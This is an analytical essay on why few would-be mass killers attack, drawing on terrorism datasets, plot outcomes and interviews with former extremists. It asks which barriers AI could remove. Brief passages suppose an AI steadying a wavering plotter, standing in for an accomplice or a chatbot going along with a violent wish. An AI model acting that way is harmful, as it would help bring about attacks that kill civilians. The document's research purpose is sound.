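# Why Few Would-Be Mass Killers Carry Out an Attack, and Which Barriers AI Could Remove

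## What has to happen between wanting an attack and carrying one out

Mass-casualty terrorism is violence by people outside government that kills or injures many victims for a political, religious or other ideological end. Far more people approve of it than attempt it. Attrition is the loss of would-be attackers and plots between intent and attack, from all causes. A barrier (some writers say "filter") is anything that ends or shrinks some share of plots at a given stage, such as missing skills, loss of nerve or a relative who calls the police. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers took up the subject mainly to help security officials spot attackers earlier. It now also matters because AI systems can give technical and practical advice to almost anyone, and whether that makes mass killing more likely depends on which barriers have kept it rare.

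### The missing attacks

A few days after the London Bridge attack of June 2017, the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins asked in RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017) why such attacks do not happen almost daily. Running down pedestrians takes little preparation or skill. Vehicles and knives are easy to get, as are firearms in the United States.

Jenkins put numbers on the puzzle. Polls by the Pew Research Center had found that 5% of America's 3.3 million Muslims viewed violent jihadists favourably, which he converted into roughly 60,000 adult men. Jihadist attacks in the United States since 2001 had killed five people each on average, and most had a single attacker. At that rate 60,000 attackers would kill 300,000 people, and even 1% of them would kill more than the 9/11 hijackers did. In nearly 16 years the actual number of homegrown jihadists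 who attacked was 25, and their victims numbered fewer than 100. That is one attacker for every 2,400 people in the pool, or about 0.04%. (The commentary prints a far smaller percentage, which looks like a slip.)

The 60,000 is the weak part of the calculation. People who tell a pollster they have a favourable opinion of militants may be thinking of a foreign war, and they have said nothing about their own plans. When only one respondent in twenty gives a particular answer, a few careless replies can also inflate the total considerably. Estimates based on polls of this kind are quite different. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) estimate that about 50,000 American adults, men and women together, think suicide bombing of civilians is at least sometimes justifiable. McCauley's essay for ProSocial World, *Extremist Violence Has Its Roots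 in Morality Not Ideology*, puts the same group at about 100,000. The 60,000 also counts the pool at a single time, whereas the 25 attackers accumulated over 16 years as people moved in and out of it. The pool covers only one ideology in one country.

The count of attackers also needs adjusting, because Jenkins reports that the authorities thwarted more than three-quarters of American plots. Including those plotters raises the count to roughly 100 people, or one in 600 of the pool. The puzzle would remain even if the pool were a tenth of Jenkins's figure, since 59 of every 60 members would still never have got as far as a plot that anyone detected.

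### Stages and exits

Between holding an extreme belief and killing people lie several steps, and a person or group can drop out at any of them.

| Stage | What it involves | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme belief | Thinking that a cause justifies violence | Never forms an intent |
| Intent | A settled wish to carry out a violent attack, before any practical step | Never starts; loses interest |
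| Mobilisation | The first practical steps, such as choosing a target or seeking a weapon; from here on there is a plot | Abandons the plot; an outsider foils it |
| Choice of weapon | Matching ambition to means | Scales down to a simpler weapon or an easier target; abandons |
| Skill and materials | Learning what the weapon demands and obtaining it | Abandons; scales down; an outsider foils the plot |
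| Attempt | Trying to carry out the attack | Fails through error or a weapon that does not work |
| Casualties | The attack goes ahead | Kills few people or nobody |

An abandoned plot is one that the plotters themselves dropped. A failed plot reached an attempt and then broke down. A foiled plot ended because police, an informant, a relative or some other outsider stepped in before the attempt. These labels can be hard to apply, because a man whom police arrest might have lost interest anyway. Jenkins concedes that not all of the thwarted American plots would have led to an attack.

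Terrorism research has often neglected mobilisation. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) criticises most scholarship for failing to separate it from radicalisation, as if people who believe in an attack naturally go on to prepare one. The paper's dataset of 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States includes people who made vague threats but never mobilised, a comparison group that most studies lack. Police seem to face a similar problem. The paper notes that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had more than 2,000 domestic and 1,000 international terrorism investigations open, many of which will never involve any mobilisation.

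Most of Jenkins's explanations concern the early stages. It is hard to persuade someone from a distance to commit murder or to die. Online enthusiasts can threaten their enemies and urge each other on, then "turn off the computer and get a beer". Friends and relatives steer some of the others away from violence. Fear of informants keeps conspiracies very small, which limits what they can attempt. A lone actor, who plans and attacks without direct help from a group, has no accomplice who might betray the plot or supply a missing skill.

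The time needed to prepare an attack is enough to prevent some of them. The perseverance rate is the share of people with intent who are still working on a plot after a given time. Someone who needs a year to prepare a weapon may lose heart, quarrel, run out of money or attract attention during that year, whereas someone who uses a car doesn't face that delay.

Part of a plan can also fail at the last stage. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck down Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had also meant to use bombs, but they were found afterwards in his vehicle and nearby (Benda and Doctor, 2025). This attack would appear as a success in a list of completed attacks, even though part of the plan failed.

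The stages describe what an attack requires, but people do not always go through them in order. Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism" (2005), an early and influential psychological model, described individuals moving from a sense of injustice to violence through stages in a fixed order. Later case histories fit the model badly. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman, for example, described people who adopted a radical ideology only after friends or relatives had brought them into a militant group.

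### Opinion and action

McCauley and Moskalenko describe radicalisation with two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. From base to top, the opinion pyramid runs from people who do not care about a cause, through sympathisers, who believe in it but do not justify violence for it, and justifiers, who do, to people who feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence. The action pyramid runs from the inert, who do nothing, through activists, who act legally, and radicals, who break the law, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels when moving up or down either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other.

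McCauley and Moskalenko write that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. The better-known figure is that one in a thousand people who merely sympathise with a terrorist organisation's goal will act, which Jensen and colleagues take from the 2017 edition of the pair's book *Friction*. The two figures are roughly consistent because they describe groups of different sizes. In the polls that McCauley and Moskalenko use, more than half of American Muslims see the war on terrorism as a war on Islam, which makes them sympathisers in the model's sense, while about 5% justify suicide bombing. The first group is about ten times the size of the second, so the same few hundred people who act make up about one in a hundred of those who justify suicide bombing and one in a thousand sympathisers. Jenkins's figure of one in 2,400 is lower still because he counts only people who carried out an attack.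 All three figures are rough ratios between a poll result and a small count, not measured rates.

A wide gap between thought and action is normal for extreme behaviour. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5% had ever attempted suicide, and another study in which as many as 91% reported homicidal thoughts. Many people also join violent groups for love, status, revenge or escape and adopt the ideas later, if at all. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) argues that radical belief cannot reliably predict terrorist behaviour. McCauley (2020) compares his and Moskalenko's model with the rival "ABC" model of James Khalil, John Horgan and Martine Zeuthen, and observes that both separate opinion from action.

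McCauley and Moskalenko argue that belief is only part of what moves many lone attackers to violence, even though acting without a group can make the step from one to the other seem direct. These attackers, they say, resemble school attackers in having a grievance, few social ties and often depression. They admit that a second type is a problem for the model: socially connected people who feel obliged to act because they have unusual sympathy for victims.

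They also suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motives, which analysts usually study, why so few people with radical opinions act on them. This bears directly on AI. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who called for jihad online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He later killed himself and others in a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan. The suggestion is plausible for a target like a CIA base, but it explains much less of Jenkins's puzzle, because nearly everybody in his pool could have found a car or a knife.

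### How many victims make a mass-casualty attack

A mass-casualty attack kills or injures many people, but researchers disagree widely about how many. Jensen and colleagues count plots intended to kill or injure at least four people. The defence-intelligence company Janes classes an attack as "macro" if it kills at least ten people, or if at least 50 are wounded or abducted. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) counts only events with more than 100 deaths.

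How rare mass-casualty attacks appear depends largely on the casualty threshold used to define them. Daniel Milton found this in *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks* (*Perspectives on Terrorism*, 2025), using records of attacks in over 100 countries from 1970 to 2020. He also found that some circumstances are associated with both large and small attacks, while others are associated with only one kind.

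How common mass-casualty attacks are depends on the threshold used to define them. *Risks from Worldwide Terrorism* analyses an older database in which only 7,401 of 19,828 events, or 37%, had any victims. The *2026 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (2026), from the Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a think tank, counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 incidents in 2025, just under two per incident. The deadliest attack killed 120 people in 2025, 237 in 2024 and over 1,100 in 2023, according to IEP's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). No attack in 2024 or 2025 would therefore meet a threshold of 1,000 deaths. Jensen and colleagues use a threshold of four intended casualties and find that mass-casualty plots have become the most common type of terrorist plot in the United States.

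*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* finds that the sizes of large attacks since 1968 roughly follow a power law, in which the share of attacks with at least *x* victims falls in proportion to *x* raised to a fixed negative power. For example, if a twentieth as many attacks reach 100 victims as reach 10, then a twentieth as many reach 1,000 as reach 100. Attacks far larger than the average follow the same pattern as the rest, with no gap between ordinary terrorism and catastrophe that would suggest a natural threshold. The model treats attacks as independent of one another, which they plainly are not, and other heavy-tailed curves might fit just as well.

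Deaths are therefore concentrated in a few events. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* (2026) counts 3,577 people murdered by terrorists in the United States from 1975 to 2025. 9/11 and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing account for more than 88% of those deaths, while the other 186 killers murdered 430 people, an average of 2.3 each. Worldwide totals mostly reflect armed groups at war, since only 1% of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside conflict-affected countries, according to an IEP summary on ReliefWeb. Such groups already have the weapons, recruits and often the territory that a plotter in a country at peace lacks.

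### Different weapons, different barriers

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons dominate discussion of mass killing but have played little part in it so far. A project at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, concluded in *Understanding and Combating Mass Casualty Terrorism (MCT)* that CBRN terrorism and mass-casualty terrorism "hardly overlap". A group with a minimum of cohesion and capability can cause mass casualties with crude weapons. Bombs were the most common weapon in mass-casualty attacks, though guns were used more often in those with mass fatalities. Many attacks that killed more than 100 people had a single attacker at the scene, often backed by a much larger support network.

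Smaller attacks use even simpler methods. A Dutch security service reviewed five years of attacks, more than a quarter of them in France (DutchNews.nl, 2019). Attackers stabbed their victims in almost half the cases, used guns in a quarter and vehicles in 17%, and one attack in five had no victims. The 2016 vehicle attack in Nice killed 86 people, but Jenkins put the average for other vehicle attacks at about five deaths.

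Attacks with knives, vehicles and, where they are easy to buy, guns require almost no special skill or materials. They must be rare mostly because few people are willing to commit them, and because relatives, informants and police stop some of those who are. Bombs are technically harder, and CBRN weapons are far harder still, partly because they require tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another and which written instructions do not fully convey. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995, had money and trained scientists and still fell far short of what it wanted. CBRN projects also need people who will stay willing for much longer than simpler attacks require.

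Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other sources. A man who plans to attack with his car needs almost no technical help, while a group that wants a biological weapon needs a lot. AI could also affect an attack in non-technical ways. It might steady someone who is losing heart, or replace an accomplice who would have gone to the police. It might equally refuse to help, talk the person out of the attack, or leave records that investigators can find. Would-be mass killers have so far dropped out at every stage from belief to attempt. At which stages would fewer of them drop out if a capable adviser were always available?

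## How many plots become attacks: the data and what they miss

To work out which barriers stop most plots, researchers need a count that includes plots that never led to an attack. The fullest American count is PIRUS-Plots (PIRUS stands for Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States), which Jensen and colleagues compiled from court records, news reports and other open sources for 1990 to 2021. Of its 1,433 crimes, 674 (almost half) are mass-casualty plots, with four or more actual or intended victims. Another 284 are violent plots with fewer victims, 243 are attacks on property by people who took steps to avoid hurting anyone, and 232 are financial crimes, such as sending money to a terrorist organisation.

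### What became of 674 American plots

The table gives the outcomes for everything except the financial crimes.

| Outcome | Property crimes | Violent plots, fewer than four victims | Mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled before the attempt | 14.4% | 41.4% | 63.8% |
| Failed in the attempt | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Weapon used | 76.5% | 51.6% | 27.9% |
| Goals achieved (part of the row above) | 76.1% | 46.1% | 9.1% |

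Outsiders stopped about 430 of the 674 mass-casualty plots, and about 56 failed during the attempt. In the other 188 or so, an attacker used a weapon, but only about 61 of these attacks killed or injured four or more people.

The last two rows reflect two definitions of success. Under the looser one, which the Global Terrorism Database also uses, a shooting succeeds once the gunman pulls the trigger, even if he misses everyone. Under the stricter one the attack has to achieve its immediate aim: at least four casualties for a mass-casualty plot, or the target's death for an assassination. The choice hardly matters for property crimes, but for mass-casualty plots it divides the success rate by three. Even the stricter definition is a long way from catastrophe, since four injuries and no deaths would satisfy it. The violent attacks that went ahead killed 1.7 people each on average and injured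 8.6. (The 9/11 hijackers are not in the data, because they radicalised abroad.)

Classifying plots as large or small involves some guesswork. Any attack that hurt four or more people automatically counts as mass-casualty. For the rest, the researchers inferred the intended number of victims from the plotters' statements and from the combination of target and weapon. If a man boasted to an informant about killing dozens, his case therefore counts as a foiled mass-casualty plot, whether or not he could have killed that many. Such cases lower the measured success rate, while automatically including attacks that hurt four or more people raises it, so it is unclear whether the 27.9% is too high or too low.

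The share of plots in the study that achieved their goals fell from 48.4% in 1990–2000 to 25.1% in 2001–2010, then barely changed, at 25.4% in 2011–2021. These rates combine property crimes with violent plots of every size, so they are weak evidence about mass-casualty plots. The share of plots in which somebody used a weapon fell more gradually over the same periods, from 54.2% to 41.6% and then 38.5%.

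Most of this decline comes from a change in what extremists were attempting. Property crimes, which usually succeed, fell from 34.3% to 10.3% of recorded crimes as environmental and animal-rights extremists became less active. Mass-casualty plots, which usually fail, grew from 34.0% to 55.4%. If each type of plot had kept its average success rate throughout, the changing mix alone would have lowered the rate of goals achieved from about 43% to about 26%, roughly three-quarters of the actual fall. Jensen and colleagues also credit the expansion of counterterrorism after 2001, and the share of plots that outsiders foiled did rise, from 40.7% to 55.7%. But by the same rough calculation, the changing mix alone would have raised that share from 39% to 53%, without any improvement in policing.

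### Who stopped them

Police often learned of plots through tips. Among foiled mass-casualty plots, tips from community members alerted the authorities in 33% of cases, and tips from friends or relatives did so in nearly 10%. Informants and undercover agents alerted them in about 25%, investigations of other crimes in 14%, and police surveillance in less than 2%. Informants also joined many cases after the authorities had learned of the plot, and they or undercover agents helped foil 316 plots in the dataset, about half of all those foiled.

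Jensen and colleagues used a regression model to compare violent plots that led to the use of a weapon with those that did not. Plots with an informant had 93% lower odds of leading to weapon use, and plots that drew a bystander's tip had 92% lower odds. The size of the local police force and the distance to the nearest FBI field office made no detectable difference. These results fit the idea that people close to the plotter matter more than the number of officers nearby, but they do not measure how many attacks the tips prevented. A tip is often the reason a plot appears in the data as foiled, so part of the association would appear even if the tips had prevented no attacks.

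The study's statement that 70% of plots fail comes from the same analysis. That analysis counts foiled plots as failures and counts each plot once for every person in it, so a conspiracy of five counts five times. Counting each violent plot once gives about 65%.

### Where the people who gave up are

Abandoned plots are hard to find in these figures. In the methods section, Jensen and colleagues define a failed plot as one that the plotters' own actions ended, and they give a decision to abandon the attack as an example. In the results section, however, a plot fails only if somebody tried to use a weapon and something went wrong. Under that second definition, a plotter who gave up fits none of the three outcomes, because nobody foiled him and he never attempted an attack. Since the three outcomes add up to 100%, the abandoned plots must be among the 8.3% that failed, under some other label,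 or missing from the data. Even if every "failed" mass-casualty plot was an abandoned one, that would make only 56 in 32 years.

Other researchers classify plots differently. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *American jihadi terrorism*, compared deadly jihadist attacks in the United States with unsuccessful plots between 1990 and 2014. They count an abandoned plot as foiled if the plotter gives up early and as failed if he gives up in the final stages. START (2017) allowed labels to overlap in its study of 121 jihadist plots against the United States, so one plot could be both completed and failed. Jensen and colleagues report that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82% of those plots. Percentages from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and none of these schemes has a separate category for abandoned plots.

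### European plots

Petter Nesser, a political scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, has recorded jihadist plots in Western Europe since 2003. In *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, Nesser (2024) calculates that counting only attacks would miss 58.2% of all attack activity, which means about 1.4 foiled plots for every attack. The foiled plots show that terrorist networks kept planning big attacks and the authorities kept stopping them. The launched attacks alone therefore give the misleading impression of a shift towards small attacks by individuals.

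In a 2019 lecture that the University of Oslo published, Nesser explained how he decides which plots to include. He looks for evidence of who the plotters were, what they meant to attack and how they had prepared. He keeps a plot if at least two of these are well documented and leaves it out if all three are uncertain. This protects the data against rumour and early leaks from intelligence officials, who may have reasons to exaggerate. It also excludes plots that ended while they were still vague. His category of foiled plots covers any plot that ended before the attempt, usually because security services stepped in but sometimes because the plotter made a mistake or changed their mind.

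The lecture puts the average yearly share of plots that don't become attacks at about 50% in Europe and 75% in the United States. The American figure means three foiled plots per attack, close to Jenkins's estimate. Nesser equates the European figure with two foiled plots per attack, but 50% would mean one. The share varies widely between countries. A study of Jordan put it at nearly 85%, and Nesser gives 74% for Britain and 41% for France.

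That difference can mislead anyone who counts only attacks. If Britain and France each had 100 plots, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59. A researcher might look for something in French society that produces more than twice as much jihadist violence, such as how France integrates immigrants, although both countries had the same number of plots. Counting only attacks can also distort trends over time. In 2018 Europe had more jihadist attacks and foiled plots combined than in any year before 2015, but many people concluded that the threat was disappearing because attacks alone had fallen to about half the level of the previous two years.

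*Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2025) tested how far this affects research on the causes of terrorism. Political scientists usually test which factors predict the number of attacks in a country. Using data on European jihadism, Hegghammer and Ketchley found that common research designs can produce different results when they count plots instead of attacks. Adjusting for the capability of each state's security services did not solve the problem. One likely reason is that general capability is a poor guide to the share of plots a service stops, which also depends on what the plotters attempt and whether anyone reports them.

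### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots

START also maintains a worldwide database of CBRN plots and attacks by ideologically motivated groups and individuals. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 (48%) were attacks or attempted attacks. That share is far higher than the 27.9% of American mass-casualty plots that led to the use of a weapon. The difference needs explaining because CBRN weapons are much harder to make and use than guns.

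The data show so many successes partly because they define success broadly. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, an account of Binder's October 2024 talk, counts 308 failed or abandoned plots and 283 "successful attacks". According to Binder's own report, the second group includes attempts. Only 65 of the 284 attacks in that report are known to have killed anyone with the agent. (Binder prints this as 31.3%, but it is 23%.) Another 28 have too little public information to count deaths, so as many as 93 attacks could have been deadly. The known deaths total 546 over 35 years, an average of fewer than two per attack.

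Chemicals were used in 83.5% of the attacks and biological agents in only 28 attacks, or about 10%. At least 43% of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency, so the record is a poor guide to what a small cell in a peaceful country could achieve.

The count of unsuccessful plots is also surely too low. START's researchers used only public sources and interviewed nobody. Their threshold for a plot is very low. An earlier version of the database counted even a group that had only discussed seeking a CBRN agent, according to a description published in 2014 by War on the Rocks, a website on security policy. A database that captured every such discussion would be enormous, but this one contains only 309 events that stopped short of an attack, or about nine a year worldwide.

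The breakdown by ideology supports the same conclusion. All 22 anti-abortion events are attacks, but only two of the 22 right-wing events are. At least one anti-abortion extremist very likely considered such a weapon and dropped the idea, so the difference probably has more to do with how each kind of case becomes public than with skill or determination.

Binder also found that a high proportion of CBRN plots were discovered through chance encounters with the police, and relatively few through informants, undercover agents or stings. If many of the known plots were found by chance, others were presumably never found. The database has grown partly because its compilers keep finding old events. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) listed 517 events for the years up to 2017. Another 76 have been added since, but no year after 2017 has had more than ten, so some of them must have happened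 earlier.

### The plots that nobody recorded

PIRUS-Plots includes a plot only if the authorities arrested, charged or convicted someone for it. The list of extremists it builds on also includes people who died in the act. Neither would include a man who buys a rifle, studies a building, loses interest and tells nobody. The dataset's comparison group of people who only made threats does not fill this gap, because prosecutors had charged all 132 of them.

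If 100 recorded mass-casualty plots had the same outcomes as those in PIRUS-Plots, outsiders would have foiled 64, 8 would have failed, and 28 would have ended with the use of a weapon. If plotters had also abandoned *u* plots without anyone noticing, the attack rate would be 28 / (100 + *u*) rather than 28%.

| Silent abandonments (*u*) | All plots | Attack rate | Share foiled | Share silently abandoned |
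|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 28% | 64% | 0% |
| 50 | 150 | 19% | 43% | 33% |
| 100 | 200 | 14% | 32% | 50% |
| 300 | 400 | 7% | 16% | 75% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 3% | 6% | 90% |

Every row has the same 28 attacks, and only the explanation for the missing attacks changes. Abandonment overtakes foiling as the most common ending once there are more than 64 silent cases, or about two for every three recorded plots, which does not seem like many.

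Nobody knows the true value of *u*, and it depends on how little someone must do for it to count as a plot. In PIRUS-Plots, researching a target is enough. By that rule, someone who spends an evening reading about a building, intending to kill people there, and then drops the idea has abandoned a plot. If a plot required a weapon, *u* would be much smaller.

The top and bottom rows suggest different concerns about AI. If outsiders stop most plots, the main concern is whether AI makes plotters harder to detect. If most plotters give up unnoticed, whether AI keeps some of them from giving up matters more.

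The missing cases also distort comparisons between plotters. In PIRUS-Plots, 58% of mass-casualty plots involved an expressed or implied threat before the attack. Jensen and colleagues find that plotters who expressed a threat had 79% lower odds of using a weapon. Talking certainly gets people caught, but a plotter who talks can enter the data whether or not he attacks, while one who tells nobody will often enter it only by attacking. The comparison therefore leaves out plotters who told nobody and gave up, which exaggerates the difference.

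Lone actors present the same difficulty. In a lecture at the University of Oslo, Nesser cited a 2016 study of European jihadists in which single attackers went undetected in 57% of cases and groups in 26%. People working alone are harder to catch, but they can also quit more easily without anyone knowing, so the share of lone plots that end in an attack is probably well below 57%.

### Stings

Some recorded plots might never have become dangerous without the police. In a sting, an informant or undercover agent poses as an accomplice and often offers the suspect help with the plan. Gruenewald and colleagues found informants in over 64% of unsuccessful American jihadist plots and undercover agents in 42%. They describe a 20-year-old student suspected of planning to bomb the Los Angeles subway. One of his online friends was an FBI informant. The plan ended when the arrest of an unrelated plotter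 frightened him, and the authorities arrested him later as he tried to leave for Syria. He seems to have abandoned the plot, but it became public only because of the investigation.

Gruenewald and colleagues doubt that the people police stop resemble those who kill. Two-thirds of the unsuccessful plots involved bombs, compared with 8% of the deadly attacks, excluding the 2002 Beltway sniper shootings. The unsuccessful plotters were also less likely to have trained or fought abroad, but that difference was not statistically significant. Early arrests could explain some of these differences. The FBI began to step in sooner after 2001, and someone arrested in the first weeks of a plot has had little time to acquire skills or choose a target. Some suspects would also have found real accomplices if an informant had not reached them first.

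In the example of 100 recorded plots, informants and undercover agents would have uncovered about 16 of the 64 foiled ones. Suppose that half of those 16 plotters would have given up on their own. The foiled share then drops from 64% to 56%, eight plots count as abandoned, and the attack rate stays at 28%. If those eight plots would not have existed without the informant, removing them from the total raises the attack rate to 28 out of 92, or 30%. Stings and unrecorded abandonments therefore both make the police look more important than they are, but only unrecorded abandonments make plots look more likely to succeed.

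Some gaps in the records make the police look less effective than they are. Security services may stop a plotter by deporting him or charging him with an unrelated crime, which leaves no public link to terrorism. Binder suspects that the CBRN database understates the role of surveillance, because many of the searches it lists probably began with a surveillance tip. Datasets also miss plots foiled privately, as when a brother takes away a gun and tells no one. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed CBRN plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, and recommends detailed case studies, which can show why a plotter stopped.

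## Why most violent extremists never try to kill many people

Interviews can reach some of the people missing from datasets of plots. The American researchers Pete Simi and Steven Windisch recorded the life histories of former white supremacists, most of whom had been violent, to find out what had kept them from mass killing. *Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2018) describes five barriers: a belief that mass killing is counterproductive, a preference for face-to-face violence, changes in focus and availability, conflict inside the organisation, and moral apprehension. An earlier version of the study, *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists* (Simi, Windisch and Sporer, 2016), reports how many people encountered each barrier.

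### Thirty-four former white supremacists

The 34 interviewees, 30 men and four women, had all belonged to violent white supremacist groups, and eight had founded one. Each interview started with the person's earliest memories and moved forward in time, usually lasting three to six hours. The researchers drew their categories of barriers from themes that recurred in the transcripts instead of testing a fixed list. They defined mass-casualty violence as attacks such as bombings and shooting sprees, in which the attacker usually keeps some distance from the victims and many people may die, but they set no minimum number of deaths. None of the 34 had carried out such an attack.

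| Barrier | People who met it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Their group saw mass killing as counterproductive | 6 |
| Preference for face-to-face violence | 11 |
| Change of focus: drugs and alcohol | 12 |
| Change of focus: children, partners, work | 13 |
| Conflict within and between groups | 15 |
| Disappointment at the movement's hypocrisy | 8 |
| Moral apprehension | 18 |

All 34 interviewees faced at least one barrier, and 21 faced several. This was almost bound to happen, because heavy drinking, quarrels and having children are common in any such group. The study did not include attackers for comparison, and some attackers have probably faced the same barriers and gone ahead. The interviewees were also recalling decisions from years earlier, and people who have left a violent movement may remember their moral objections more easily than their fear of prison.

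Simi and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the 34 people in their sample came to an attack. They describe several as having radicalised to the point of an attack, but they also write that mass killing never seems to have been an option for anyone in the sample, although many said they had been open to it. The barriers probably stopped most of the 34 before they formed any intent. Only one of the quoted accounts describes an imminent attack.

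### How each barrier works, and what could weaken it

Most of the 34 people in the study had joined groups that endorsed mass killing, but six had joined groups that condemned it. A man identified as Jake said his group did not want recruits who would commit violence in its name, because they would attract federal investigators and put off the ordinary white people it hoped to win over. Ben, from another group, said members would be beaten only if they gave the organisation a bad name. This barrier depends on what a group thinks it can gain, and it can also fail if members decide that normal politics is over. For *On the permissibility of homicidal violence* (2020), Windisch, Simi and colleagues interviewed 91 former white supremacists. The interviewees mostly regarded killing as immoral and politically useless, but thought it could be right as defence in a "racial holy war" or by divine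 command.

Eleven people preferred to fight at close quarters. Several thought guns were cowardly, and some enjoyed watching the effect on the victim, so a bomb would offer them neither status nor pleasure. Simi and colleagues found no sign that street fighting had made anyone want to carry out a larger attack, and the man who came closest to a mass-casualty attack had no history of violence. This is only one case, but it suggests that a record of assaults is a poor guide to who might attempt mass killing. However, Windisch, Simi and colleagues (2018) interviewed 89 former white supremacists and found that habitual violence made people callous, which could weaken their other inhibitions. Someone who prefers close combat could also still stab many people in a crowd, but would have little interest in a weapon that kills out of sight.

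Distractions leave some extremists with less time and attention for an attack. For 12 people, the distraction was drugs or alcohol. Jeremy told his group that he liked cocaine better than the movement, and Jack said methamphetamine had saved his life because he could think only about where to get more. People who made violent plans while drinking had usually dropped them by the next morning. But those who used drugs or alcohol often became more involved in burglary, robbery and spontaneous assaults.

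Thirteen people, including Jack, had jobs, partners or children to look after. Chase thought about assassinating President Clinton but went no further, and said his attention was on his children. Sobriety, divorce or unemployment could free up time for such people. A plan that takes an afternoon also interferes with family life much less than one that takes a year. Simi and colleagues acknowledge that parenthood does not always restrain people, citing the married couple with a baby who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015.

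Conflict inside the movement affected 15 people. Chester complained that concerts always ended with somebody fighting over a girlfriend, and Jack asked how they could fight a war if they all hated each other. Members grew tired of the infighting and lost faith in the movement. One interviewee, Abby, suspected that members also fought each other when they would otherwise have attacked outsiders. Simi and colleagues blame weak leaders who could not offer members a shared purpose, so a capable leader could weaken this barrier. Someone who gives up on a group may also keep its beliefs, and infighting would no longer restrain them if they acted alone.

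Moral apprehension was the most common barrier, affecting 18 people. Keith had expected to take part in the largest attack of its kind in American history. He carried a bomb into a church, saw the people inside and could not go through with it. First-hand accounts of abandoned plots like his are rare. Others did a great deal of harm but were unwilling to kill. Blake, for example, had once tried to hit someone with a truck, but said he had never really wanted to kill anyone.

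Simi and colleagues explain these scruples with the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, the ways people excuse the harm they do. People may spread the responsibility, treat victims as less than human, play down the consequences or use phrases such as "collateral damage". Eighteen people could not excuse mass killing in these ways. Anything that makes the excuses easier weakens the barrier, whether it is a persuasive leader, a belief in holy war or a chatbot that goes along with a violent wish. Distance could also weaken it, since Keith changed his mind only when he saw the people he was about to kill. But some former extremists began to have doubts after watching television coverage of the Oklahoma City casualties, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism*, so doubts can arise without being at the scene.

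### Extremists who attacked and extremists who did not

To work out which barriers matter, researchers need to compare people who never attacked with people who did. Schuurman (2020), in *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, criticizes researchers for too often trying to explain terrorism by studying only terrorists. Even if every attacker had experienced poverty or felt a sense of injustice, that would explain little, because far more people with the same background and beliefs never attack.

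Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence*, compared 103 extremists who had helped plan, prepare or carry out a terrorist attack with 103 who had not. All 206 had believed that terrorism was justified. Half were jihadists and half were right-wing extremists, mostly from Europe and North America and active between 1980 and 2020. The researchers chose a comparison group of people who had already left extremism, which makes it less likely that the police had stopped them before they could attack. Many in the comparison group had committed hate crimes or vandalism, or had been in court for offences such as spreading propaganda.

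The table shows the factors that remained statistically significant when the researchers analyzed them together. An odds ratio above 1 means the factor was associated with higher odds of involvement in an attack, and one below 1 means lower odds.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group or movement regards violence as the only effective strategy | 14.1 | 4.7–42.4 |
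| Access to guns or explosives | 10.0 | 3.0–33.4 |
| Self-control (each extra point on a six-point scale) | 0.49 | 0.31–0.77 |
| Member of an extremist group | 0.21 | 0.06–0.76 |
| Raising children while radicalised | 0.20 | 0.05–0.91 |

The intervals are wide because only 156 people had complete enough records for this analysis. The figures also cannot predict who will attack, because the researchers made attackers half of the sample, although they are a tiny minority of extremists. Suppose one in 1,000 extremists outside exclusively violent movements took part in an attack. An odds ratio of 14 would then imply that only about 14 in 1,000 inside such movements did.

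The results on access to weapons and on self-control need particular caution. Getting hold of weapons counted as preparing an attack, so attackers were bound to have more access to them. The information about self-control came from different kinds of sources for the two groups. The researchers had only secondary sources, such as news reports and court judgments, for 85 of the attackers but for just 32 of the others, many of whom described their own lives in interviews or memoirs. Journalists may portray terrorists as more reckless than former extremists portray themselves, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

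Fifteen of the 103 attackers were raising children while radicalised, compared with 35 of 102 others, which supports what Simi's interviewees said. Having a partner made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for children and the other factors.

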